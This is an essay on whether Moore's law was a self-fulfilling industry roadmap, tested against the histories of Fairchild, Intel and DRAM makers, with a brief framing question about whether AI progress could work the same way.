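# Moore's law as a self-fulfilling industry roadmap, and whether AI progress could work the same way

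## What Moore's law says and how a forecast could make itself true

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in April 1965, with a doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. The first chips of 1959 held a single transistor. By 2017, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, some held 30 billion.

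There are several explanations for such a long and regular rise. One is that chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers came to treat the forecast as a schedule and put in whatever effort it took to keep to it. On this view, the trend was steady because the people producing it expected it to be. The same question now arises of whether expectations help keep progress in artificial intelligence steady, since several measures of it also rise at a roughly constant rate and companies also announce their plans years ahead.

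### Components, wafers and nodes

A component is a single working part of a circuit. Most are transistors, which act as switches; others are resistors, diodes and capacitors. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many components formed on it. The manufacturer prints many copies of the circuit across a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into chips. The printing process is called lithography. Usually, a machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the exposed pattern into the layer beneath. Yield is the share of finished chips that work. A single flaw can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one than a small chip is.

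Moore built his forecast on these facts. A chip costs about the same to make whether it carries ten components or twenty, so crowding more onto it makes each one cheaper. Crowding also lowers the yield. If a chip costs C to make, carries n components and works a fraction y(n) of the time, then each working component costs

C / (n × y(n)).

The cost falls as n rises, until the falling yield outweighs the gain and the cost climbs again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest point at about 50 components for that year, and expected it to move to about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975 as manufacturing improved. He saw no need for fundamental research or new processes: "Only the engineering effort is needed." He wrote that yields could go as high as the economics justified. Such a forecast is partly about how hard firms will try, so their belief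 in it could affect the result.

A technology node is one generation of chip manufacturing. Historically, each node had features about 30% smaller than the last. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a component at the new node takes up about half the area, and a chip of the same size holds twice as many. A new node every two years therefore doubles the count every two years, even without larger chips or better layouts. The time between nodes is called the cycle. Chipmakers have to order lithography machines and build factories in time for each node, so their business plans turn the general forecast about components into specific dates.

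### The versions of the law

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years. After t years it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/T. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, a constant doubling time therefore plots as a straight line. A longer doubling time gives a flatter line, and a change in the doubling time gives a bend. Ten years contain 10/T doublings, so growth per decade is 2^(10/T). Small differences in T have large effects:

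| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Popular version | Computer performance, though many writers apply it to components | 18 months | About 100-fold |

Moore drew his 1965 trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's online history of the forecast. His figure of 65,000 for 1975 is about what you get by starting with one transistor in 1959 and doubling the number every year.

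Ten years later, Moore (1975) calculated in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the largest chips had grown about 20 times in area since 1959 and that finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together, these changes account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Annual doubling over the same period comes to about 65,000-fold, and Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to cleverer circuits and layouts that wasted less silicon. He thought such improvements could add perhaps another factor of four. After that, only bigger chips and finer lines would be left, and by the end of the decade the number of components per chip might double every two years.

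The revision also changed what the law measured. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the 1965 paper was about the chips with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 speech was about the most complex chips on sale, and that Moore picked the speech's data points because they lay near the limit of what manufacturers could do.

Moore attributed the 18-month figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, in an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. House reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because complexity was doubling every two years and transistors were also getting faster. "I never said 18 months," Moore added. People still applied the 18-month figure to component counts. Tuomi found that in April 2002 Intel's website attributed an 18-month doubling of transistors to the 1965 paper. The 2001 edition of the industry's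 international roadmap (a published schedule of the technical capabilities an industry will need) defined the law the same way, but based its near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives two years, "with minimal rise in cost".

This confusion is a problem for the claim that Moore's law guided the industry, because firms cannot keep to a common schedule if each has a different doubling period in mind. Tuomi calculates that over four decades, doubling every year and doubling every three years give results that differ by about eight orders of magnitude. If a forecast did coordinate the firms, it must have been something more exact than the popular phrase, such as a date for the next memory chip or process node.

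### How straight the record was

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the standard memory chip and for many years was the first product made with each new manufacturing process. It consists of one small cell repeated many times, so its density is a good gauge of how finely the industry could print circuits. An exponential curve fitted to the density of 43 DRAM chips, from five generations that reached the market between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, doubles about every 26 months and explains 76% of the variation. That is a reasonable fit, but density at that rate grew more than a hundredfold over the period, and almost any smooth rising curve would capture much of so large an increase. Chips also grew larger, so the number of components per chip rose somewhat faster than density.

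Transistor counts grew less regularly in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Tuomi fitted separate trends to Intel's processors and found that the count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, with a great deal of scatter, then about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. At these rates, growth per decade fell from about 44-fold to 12-fold to less than 5-fold.

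Measured from end to end, the same series fits Moore's 1975 rate much more closely. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors by Tuomi's figures, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is just over 14 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 24 and a half months, which is within weeks of the doubling time Moore forecast. In the Pentium years alone, however, progress was less than half as fast as he forecast.

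Part of the recovery at the end came about because Intel began to put more of the computer's fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, and memory packs transistors more densely than processing circuits do. Tuomi gives the example of the Celeron. The version Intel introduced in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the one it introduced a couple of months later, with extra memory on the chip, had 19 million. The increase had little to do with smaller features.

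The choice of date also matters, because an author who can move points by several years can make most curves look straight. Chipmakers were selling 16-kilobit DRAMs in 1976, but Tuomi notes that the same chip could reasonably be dated to about 1983 based on shipments.

The longest test, *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021), covers Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Transistor counts doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months afterwards, close to both of Moore's versions. Density, measured as transistors per unit of chip area in each year's densest product, doubled every 17 months until about 1973 and every 33 months from then on. But two constant growth rates described density poorly, because it stayed above or below the trend for years at a stretch. A model with six S-shaped waves fitted better, even after a statistical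 penalty for its extra parameters. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three years or more.

Some of that stair pattern comes from the method. Nearly all the later points come from one company, and a company that releases chips on a new process every few years will produce steps in any series of its best chips, whatever the rest of the industry is doing. Even so, the result agrees with Tuomi's on the main point: the average rate from the mid-1970s onward held up well over decades, but the pace over any five or ten years could be half the average or double it. Any explanation of Moore's law has to account for a stable average with large swings around it, rather than the perfectly straight line in popular charts.

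### Beliefs that create their own evidence

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The term comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can pay all its depositors at once. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a forecast in ways that stop it from coming true.

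Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. That condition is hard to apply to chips, because nobody can know what the rate of progress in 1975 would have been without a forecast. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a more workable definition, in which a person acts on a belief and the action makes it true. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had believed something else. This allows the belief to be arbitrary without being false. For chips, the claim would be that doubling would have taken three years if the industry had believed it would.

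Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a simple reading of the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention. Chipmaking lies somewhere between a convention and a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an IEEE Spectrum essay for the law's fiftieth anniversary, the historian Cyrus Mody described company heads who feel bound to the trend because they believe their partners and rivals are. They know that people keep it going, but still experience it as outside their control. The neutral term for what these companies have in common is a shared target, meaning a rate or date of improvement that several organisations plan around, each expecting the others to do the same.

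Mody also explained why the chip industry in particular might need a shared schedule. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step forces changes to the steps before and after it, so companies have to start planning long before the generation of chips that needs the change. A date that everybody accepts lets the maker of a lithography machine and the maker of the coating it exposes have their products ready at the same time, even though neither knows the other's plans in detail.

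Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had made the more general argument two decades earlier. Economists used the phrase "natural trajectory" for a technology that keeps improving in one direction, as if by its own momentum. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) replied that such patterns persist partly because technologists believe they will. He cited Moore's law as an example of a belief that had become self-fulfilling by guiding technical and investment decisions.

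MacKenzie's best evidence was about supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in that business broadly agreed that the machines would improve roughly tenfold every five years. The designer of one of them, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had used such an expectation to decide that the new machine had to be ten times as fast as the one before it. A chip expert told the designer to expect about a fourfold gain from faster components, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once.

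The expected rate pushed designers to find the missing 2.5, but it also held them back, because aiming for twentyfold would have meant a greater risk of failure and a price that few customers would pay. A forecast that gives people both a reason to keep improving and a point at which they have done enough could produce steady progress, rather than the race that would result if it only spurred them on.

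MacKenzie's evidence for this was thin, as he partly acknowledged. He had one designer's account, and had not yet been able to interview Seymour Cray, the most famous builder of supercomputers, or the Japanese designers. He said he knew of almost no published research into what caused Moore's law, so his claim about it was a proposal for historians to check. He also accepted that the physical world sets limits. The widespread belief in the 1960s that airliners would keep getting faster did not make them do so.

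Merton's own example is another reason for caution. Biggs reviewed the statistical research on American bank failures and found little sign that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed were already different in fundamental ways from those that survived, so the depositors' belief had mostly followed the facts. If the textbook case of a self-fulfilling prophecy looks doubtful, the claim that Moore's law fulfilled itself should also be checked against the evidence.

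### Three claims and four tests

Writers who call Moore's law self-fulfilling usually mean several things at once. The Computer History Museum, for instance, describes it in one sentence as both a self-fulfilling prophecy and a driving principle of the industry. There are three separate claims here, and each could be true without the others.

The weakest claim is that people used the forecast in planning. This is well supported. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, concludes that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. But harbour masters plan by tide tables, and their planning has no effect on the tides. Use in planning shows only that a forecast had the opportunity to affect events.

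A stronger claim is that the forecast made chips improve faster on average than they would have without it. Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all.

The third claim is that the forecast made the pace steady. This is endogenous straightness, meaning that a trend is steady because the people producing it adjust their effort to a shared target. Faster progress is not necessarily steadier. Fierce competition with no agreed dates could make progress faster but very uneven, while a target that mainly restrained ambition could make it steadier but slower. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also doesn't prove that anyone was aiming for one. Biggs plots the monthly takings of Charles Ponzi's 1920 investment fraud, which rose along such a line because each round of paid-off investors brought in the next.

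If Moore's law has held steady because firms adjust their effort, the industry should speed up after a delay to get back towards its original schedule. Without that adjustment, it would continue at its usual pace from a later starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip generation arrives about six months early or late, at random. If nobody corrects for this, the errors accumulate, and after nine generations the industry will typically be 18 months off its original schedule (six months times the square root of nine). If firms instead make up half of any gap in the next generation, the typical error stays at about seven months however long the series runs.

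Four tests help to tell the claims apart, and they apply equally to chips and to AI.

1. Did decision-makers plan by the target? The best evidence is a budget, a product plan or an order for machines from the time, with the rate or date written into it. Recollections count for less, because by the time people gave them everybody knew that the forecast had held.

2. Did a change of target come before a change of pace? This is Biggs's counterfactual in practical form, and it has a trap in it. Moore forecast a slower rate in 1975 because he could see one source of growth running out, so a slowdown would have followed whether or not anybody listened to him. A new target carries more weight when no technical news of that sort lies behind it.

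3. Did effort rise to hold the rate? If each doubling is harder than the last, a constant pace requires more money and more engineers every time. Rising spending by itself fits a growing market just as well. Spending that jumps when a schedule is in danger, and eases off when a firm is ahead, is much better evidence that the target was setting the effort.

4. Did the pace change when coordination lapsed? This comes closest to an experiment, since it removes the shared target and leaves the engineers and factories in place. The difficulty is that firms may stop coordinating precisely because the next step has become too hard or too expensive, in which case the pace would have dropped anyway.

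## Moore's own forecast as a planning and sales tool at Fairchild and Intel, 1965–1980

As head of research at Fairchild and then a founder of Intel, Moore had more influence than most forecasters over whether his forecast came true. But he could give orders only to his own engineers, and the industry had no common schedule until much later. The years from 1965 to 1980 show how far a forecast could shape decisions inside one or two companies, and whether other companies were taking notice of it yet.

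### The cost argument of 1965

According to the Computer History Museum, the forecast began as an internal Fairchild paper before it became a magazine article. Many potential customers still needed persuading. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that integrated circuits then cost considerably more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and that the military was the main buyer. Critics also argued that if only 20% of transistors worked, a circuit with eight of them would work 0.2⁸ of the time, or about once in 390,000 attempts. Moore replied in the article that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single devices. His main message, he wrote later, was that integrated circuits would lead to much cheaper products.

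Moore supported his forecast with a U-shaped curve for each year, plotting cost per component against the number of components on a chip. Adding components lowered the cost of each one until falling yields raised it again. The lowest cost came at about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to come at 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. The chip with the lowest cost per component would then have 20 times as many components as in 1965 and cost twice as much.

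The 65,000 figure came from a second graph, in which Moore plotted the number of components that minimized the cost per component on a logarithmic scale and extended the line for ten years. The two graphs do not quite agree. Doubling every year from a single transistor in 1959 gives 2,048 components in 1970, about twice the figure from the cost curves. The growth from 10 to 50 components in three years on those curves is a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Moore described the rate as "roughly a factor of two per year". The economics explained why the number should rise, but one doubling a year was a round figure based on a handful of Fairchild products. The latest of these, with about 60 components, was still in Moore's laboratory when he plotted it.

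Moore also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. At the tolerances manufacturers already used, transistors could be placed two thousandths of an inch apart, or 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch. The circuit would need about a quarter of a square inch, which would fit on the wafers of the time, usually an inch or more across.

The industry came close to Moore's forecast in a way he had not foreseen. Lines on the most complex chips shrank from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and by 1975 Moore expected the largest chips of 1980 to cover only 0.09 square inches. This is consistent with engineers working towards his number, but also with customers simply paying for more components and not minding how manufacturers fitted them in.

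In 1964 the industry had no agreed view of its future. At a conference that year, Moore heard executives from several leading companies make predictions. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year (a logic gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three were right, the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but he later decided that Knowles had been right and Haggerty had been the furthest off.

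### From a graph to an instruction

At Fairchild, Moore used his forecast of yearly doubling as an instruction to the laboratory, according to the historian Christophe Lécuyer in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers, speeches by Andrew Grove, who later became Intel's chief executive, and interviews with people from Fairchild and Intel, so the finding does not rest only on the memories of people who already knew the forecast had held. Moore also used the doubling in public. In 1967, according to EEJournal, he had his colleague Harry Sello prepare slides of chips that illustrated it for a talk.

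Lécuyer finds that Intel factored the expected growth into its transistor budgets and its decisions to buy equipment. A transistor budget is the number of transistors a chip's designers can use. A processor takes years to design, so they have to estimate at the start how many transistors the factory will be able to fit on a chip when they finish. If they guess too low, a rival's chip will do more, and if they guess too high, their own will be too large to make at a reasonable yield. Equipment buyers face a similar problem, because a machine that suits today's chips may be too coarse for the next generation.

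An episode from the mid-1970s shows how uncertain such estimates were. Some Intel engineers proposed a processor, at first called the 8816, that would build in functions other companies left to software. Moore set up a three-person committee to review the idea. One member was Dave House, who later ran Intel's microprocessor business and described the episode in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave House* (2004). House objected that the chip would have to go to memory ten times to fetch a single piece of data. Designers could avoid this only by putting large tables on the chip, and there was no room for them.

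The committee could not agree and gave three separate reports. Intel's executives started the project anyway, more or less as an experiment, and it became the company's official next generation. It then kept falling further behind schedule. Meanwhile, House got a simpler chip, the 8086, into development as a stopgap, and Intel ended up selling that one instead.

House's account may be a little too neat, since it shows that he was right. Still, Moore oversaw the review, and the executives took advice from Carver Mead, the Caltech professor whom Moore credited with coining the phrase "Moore's law". Moore and Mead were as well placed as anyone to estimate from the curve how many transistors a design could use. Yet Intel committed itself to a design that, in House's view, the silicon of the time could not support, so knowing roughly how fast chips would improve did not settle what the company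 should build.

### The 1975 revision and the memory chip that failed

The three sources of growth in Moore's 1975 speech multiply together, so their relative importance is easier to see in doublings:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | About 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | About 32 | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in devices and circuits | About 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | About 65,000 | 16.0 |

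Moore measured the contributions of larger chips and finer lines. He plotted the areas of some of the largest chips, and for finer lines he averaged the width of the lines and the spaces between them, then worked out how many more structures would fit in the same area. He attributed the remaining growth to cleverness, which he calculated by dividing the total of 65,000 by the 640 that larger chips and finer lines could explain. He took that total from the yearly doubling law itself, so any error in the law also affected his estimate of cleverness.

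Moore had a good reason to expect no more than two further doublings from cleverness. Much of it had consisted of removing wasted space, such as the areas that isolated one component from another, and that space would run out. Intel was working on a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them from one position to the next. The components inside its array need no electrical contacts, so they can sit as close together as the printing process allows, which leaves no spare space for a better layout to remove.

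Without the contribution from cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over 16 years, or about one every 21 months. Moore later explained that, for simplicity, he had rounded cleverness's share up to half of the total, which changed the forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, doubling every 21 months gives more than 50-fold growth, while doubling every 24 months gives 32-fold growth. Both versions of the law used round numbers that fitted the evidence but did not follow exactly from it.

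Intel had CCD memories of 32, 64 and 256 kilobits on the way, and Moore thought they would sustain the yearly doubling for a few more years before the slowdown. He therefore allowed five years for the rate to change.

The CCD memories failed because alpha particles, a form of radiation from the chips' own packaging, could wipe out several bits at a time. Intel introduced one CCD memory product and then gave up on the technology, and Moore found that the industry's pace had slowed immediately. If yearly doubling had continued until 1980, the most complex chips would have held 32 times as many components as in 1975, compared with less than six times as many if the number doubled every two years.

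This is close to a test of whether the forecast set the pace. Moore, by then head of Intel, had publicly predicted several more years of rapid growth, and one technical failure removed the means of achieving it. MacKenzie's supercomputer designer, faced with a shortfall, looked elsewhere for the missing factor of 2.5. If chipmakers had felt equally bound to Moore's numbers, they should have tried to make up the difference with larger chips or finer lines. The immediate drop suggests that the available technology set the pace in these years.

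The test is weaker than it looks, though, because few people may have adopted the target. In a 2005 interview, Moore said he did not think anybody had planned their business around the 1975 forecast, or even paid attention to it. Lécuyer's evidence suggests that Moore understated the forecast's influence at his own company, but does not contradict him about other companies.

### Selling chips that did not exist yet

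Customers could also help a forecast come true. A computer maker's choice of processor determined what software its machines could run, and switching later was expensive, so it wanted to know what chips would come next. Lécuyer describes House "selling futures" to such buyers, who then designed products and software for chips that Intel had not yet made. A delay to the next chip would then disrupt the customers' plans as well as Intel's.

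Intel came to this method under pressure. *Intel's designs on the microcomputer market*, a press report from December 1976, cited an estimate that the company's microprocessor sales would grow 80% that year but that it would lose market share because the rest of the industry's sales were doubling. By late 1979, customers who compared the 8086 with chips from Motorola and Zilog often ranked it third. Intel responded with Operation Crush, a year-long sales campaign that its organisers described in the Computer History Museum's *Intel Crush Oral History Panel* (2014).

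Until then, House recalled, Intel had a strict rule against discussing future products before it was time to sell them, since anything customers heard would soon reach competitors. For Crush, Intel printed a "futures catalog" of chips still in development, including the 80186 and 80286, and gave it only to people who attended its seminars. House said Intel tried selling its next chips because its existing ones had not been doing well against those of its rivals. Regis McKenna, who handled the advertising, called it "a little smoke and mirrors." Jeff Katz, the product manager for the 8086, explained that customers could get to the future chips only by starting with the ones Intel was already selling.

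The catalogue left out the timing figures engineers would need to design circuits around the new chips. It offered a family of processors and an upgrade path for customers' software. This put Intel under pressure to deliver better, compatible processors, but did not commit it to a particular number of transistors. Such customer expectations can keep a company developing new generations without holding it to a doubling every two years.

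The campaign's own target shows how Intel could make an arbitrary number come true. Somebody suggested 1,000 "design wins", or customers' decisions to build a product around an Intel chip, and during planning this somehow became 2,000. That meant about one win a month per salesperson, roughly three times the previous rate. Intel promised a trip to Tahiti to those who met their quotas, provided that their whole district did too. It also spent about $2 million on advertising, having never before spent more than a few hundred thousand. Katz put the result at just over 2,300 wins, while Intel gives around 2,500.

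The 2,000 figure changed what people did, although nobody had derived it from a study of the market. Intel's managers could set rewards, move budgets and review progress every week, but they had no such control over the firms that supplied their materials and machines. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law so heavily in the wider industry.

The most valuable win was the IBM PC. According to House, the IBM team planned to use an 8-bit processor from Zilog, and he argued that another 8-bit machine would never beat Apple's, which was already established. He offered the 8088, a version of the 8086 that handled 16 bits internally but exchanged data with the rest of the computer 8 bits at a time, so it worked with cheap support chips already on the market. IBM could move to a full 16-bit version when costs had fallen and keep its software. House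 also had to promise to cut the 8088's price to $5 within two years.

IBM announced the PC in August 1981, and it sold far better than expected. Intel had promised to charge very little for the 8088, the chip inside it, so it had a strong reason to hurry the next generation. As House put it, the company had to get IBM off the 8088 and onto something that made money.

This may be the most convincing example of expectations speeding up progress in these years, and it depended little on Moore's graph. Chip prices regularly fell as manufacturers gained experience and competitors copied their products, so House could count on lower prices without any forecast of components per chip.

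### Choosing the points

The early record also looks more regular than it was, partly because of the points Moore chose. His *1995 SPIE Speech*, given to a society of optical engineers, describes the points he had added for 1965 to 1975 as several of the most complex circuits on sale. That choice was sensible for showing what manufacturers could do, but it left out products well short of the limit. It also gave his employers a large part in the result. The last point in the 1965 article was a Fairchild chip not yet on sale, and the last in the 1975 speech was the CCD memory that Intel was developing.

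The 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find any product from those years whose complexity came close to the potential limit. So in the first years after he published his forecast, when yearly doubling was supposed to be guiding his laboratory, the chips on the market fell below the line.

The cause seems to have been a shortage of designs that needed so many components, which Fairchild could not fix by instructing a laboratory to increase what the company was able to make. Moore had recognized in 1965 that a large circuit is expensive to design, so a manufacturer has to sell many identical copies or find a cheaper way to design it. He warned that building big systems from smaller chips might be more economical. Memory later solved much of the problem, because it repeats one simple cell and almost every computer needs it.

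Robert Noyce, who had founded both Fairchild and Intel with Moore, then brought the graph to a much larger audience in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He reproduced Moore's 1975 data without adding any newer chips. Moore had labeled the data "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce labeled it simply as circuit complexity, so readers could easily take it for a record of chips in general. Noyce also wrote that no significant departure from Moore's law had yet appeared. By Moore's later account, the pace had already changed, and the missing chips from 1975 to 1977 would have shown it.

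Moore's 1975 revision similarly looks better in hindsight because popular accounts usually mention the two-year doubling but omit his prediction that it would begin five years later. He was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would begin, and he later said he would have been much more accurate if he had started the new slope in 1975. A graph that omits the years when products fell behind cannot show whether the industry progressed steadily, though none of this means that it was slow or that anyone invented the data.

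### The early years on the four tests

The evidence that companies used Moore's law for planning is good for Moore's own companies but poor for others. Signetics, a chipmaker founded by former Fairchild engineers in 1961, based its plans on what its competitors were doing and used Moore's law only as reassurance. Signetics is only one firm, but its close links to Fairchild make it one of the first places you would expect to find the forecast in use if it had spread early as a planning tool. Intel's *Moore's Law graph* presents the law as the principle that guided chip development from 1965 onward. Moore himself was more cautious, writing that the industry did not analyse its pace explicitly at first, and only gradually recognised a pattern and tried to continue it.

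The second test, whether a new target came before a new pace, counts against the self-fulfilling explanation. The slowdown came years earlier than forecast and had a technical cause. A change of pace that firms chose would be a better test. Moore described a later one, in which chipmakers moved from a new process generation every three years to one every two to get ahead of the competition.

The evidence on whether the forecast increased effort is mixed. If it guided Intel's equipment purchases, it probably affected how much the company invested and when. But Operation Crush, the surge of effort that Intel's managers described in most detail, was a response to Motorola and Zilog, and the money went into selling chips Intel had already designed. After 1975, chipmakers did not raise the number of components per chip back to the original trend line, as they would have if they were making up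 for lost time.

The fourth test, which looks at what happens when coordination lapses, is hard to apply to these years because there was hardly any coordination, but the period is still a useful comparison. Chips went from one component to tens of thousands in about 16 years while companies held very different expectations and mostly watched one another, so rapid exponential growth did not depend on a shared target. A target might still have made later growth steadier, but the gap in Moore's data makes it hard to know how uneven progress was without one.

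## The three-year memory-chip cycle and the race with Japan, 1976–1992

From the mid-1970s, memory-chip makers kept to a more exact timetable than any Moore had published. About every three years they released a DRAM with four times the capacity of the previous one. American and Japanese firms competed in each generation without a joint plan, so this period is a better test than Intel's early years of whether firms held one another to a schedule.

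### Four times the capacity every three years

Intel's DRAM of 1970 stored 1,024 bits, or 1K. The Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays* dates the 4K chip to 1973, the 16K to 1976, the 64K to 1979 and the first gigabit chip to 2000. A gigabit is about a million times 1K, so capacity doubled 20 times in 30 years, or once every 18 months on average.

The economist Kenneth Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) explains how manufacturers fit four times as many memory cells on each new generation of DRAM. New lithography machines arrived about every three years and halved the area each component needed, so quadrupling the cells would still have doubled the chip's area. In practice, each new DRAM was only about 1.4 times as large as the last, because designers packed the cells more tightly and, from the late 1980s, built them in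 three dimensions. Over the six generations behind that estimate, the savings multiply to about sixfold. Moore had thought in 1975 that clever design could add only another factor of four.

Capacity per unit of area therefore grew by a factor of about 2.9 per generation (4 divided by 1.4), doubling every two years. The growth in bits per chip fits the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, while the growth in bits per square millimetre fits the 1975 version.

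Flamm thinks the three-year cycles of memory chips and lithography machines were connected. DRAMs were usually the first product of each new process, and they sold in larger numbers than any other advanced chip. Toolmakers therefore had good reason to aim for the next DRAM, and a chipmaker that wanted to move sooner might find that the machines were not ready.

The cycle looks less regular when measured by mass production. Hitachi announced its 64K chip in 1979 but did not mass-produce it until the start of 1981. In June 1983, according to the news report *256K RAM chip samples out*, six Japanese companies were sending 256K samples to large customers and expected full production within a year or two. By 1986 Toshiba could make a million one-megabit chips a month. By these dates, the step from 64K to 256K took roughly four years and the step to one megabit about two. Three years was a good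 average, but a firm that planned its factories around it could easily have been wrong by a year.

### The cost of arriving late

According to Flamm, quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by about 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, and by about 20% a year over the following nine years. At the faster rate, a firm that reached the market two years late would get 36% of the price that the first sellers had charged. It would also have higher costs than those sellers, because they would already have two years' experience of making the chips.

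Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this advantage with quarterly data on 32 firms and seven DRAM generations from 1974 to 1992. They estimated that a chip's unit cost fell by about 20% each time the total number produced doubled. Most of the saving came from better yields. Early in a chip's life as many as nine in ten might be faulty, and later fewer than one in ten. If Q is the number of chips a firm has made so far, the cost of the next one is roughly

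C(Q) = C(1) × Q^(−0.32),

since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Suppose the leader has made 8 million chips and a latecomer 1 million. The leader is three doublings ahead, so its costs are about half the latecomer's (0.8³ = 0.51).

Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned from one another as well as from their own production. They estimated that a chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much experience as one made in-house. The latecomer's experience is then equivalent to making 3.4 million chips and the leader's to making 8.3 million, so the latecomer's costs are about a third higher. This is still a serious handicap when customers can buy the same part elsewhere. The estimates are uncertain because Irwin and Klenow had no cost records and inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed.

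Computer makers could not simply swap one firm's 4K chip for another's, because Intel and Motorola sold chips with 22 pins, Texas Instruments with 18 and Mostek with 16. Tsugio Makimoto, who organised Hitachi's 64K project, recalls in *World Top Position in DRAM* that Hitachi developed six series of 4K chips as it tried to follow the market. Engineers from the industry then began meeting to agree on standards, and Makimoto attended in 1976 and 1977. The standards covered the form of the chip and left each firm to choose its own launch date, but they made a late launch more costly because customers could now buy an interchangeable chip from a rival.

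Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips did little to lower costs in the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. A company that was late with its 64K chip could therefore, in principle, start level with its rivals at 256K, if it still had the money to try. Japanese firms also learned no faster than others from a given amount of production, so their advantage in the 64K generation must have come from something else, such as starting earlier or making more chips.

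### The 64K race

Japanese chipmakers were some years behind American ones in the mid-1970s. Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five of them (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba) together in a research programme on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), or chips with more than about 100,000 components. The government paid about 40% of the cost. The programme concentrated on manufacturing methods. Memory chips were an obvious use for these methods because every maker sold much the same product and competed on price and quality.

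Economists still disagree about how much the programme achieved. Flamm cautiously credits it with helping to lower manufacturing costs. Irwin and Klenow found that production know-how spread between countries about as easily as within them, which is evidence against the idea that Japanese firms shared lessons American firms could not get. But their data begin when a firm starts shipping chips, so they would miss most of what the companies had already learned together in the laboratory.

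Hitachi started its 64K project in July 1978, around when its monthly output of 16K chips passed 100,000, and finished development in May 1979. Large customers then tested the chips at length before ordering any. Makimoto remembers that IBM took more than six months to approve a different Hitachi memory product, made by stacking two 16K chips.

For the 64K generation, Japanese firms mostly improved their 16K designs and kept more radical ideas for later. Most American firms tried to get ahead by building in techniques they would need for 256K chips. Nearly all of them ran into unexpected problems, and the Japanese firms reached the market almost two years before them. Earlier, when only a few American companies could make such a chip, a delay at all of them would have postponed the generation, but now customers could buy from Japanese firms instead.

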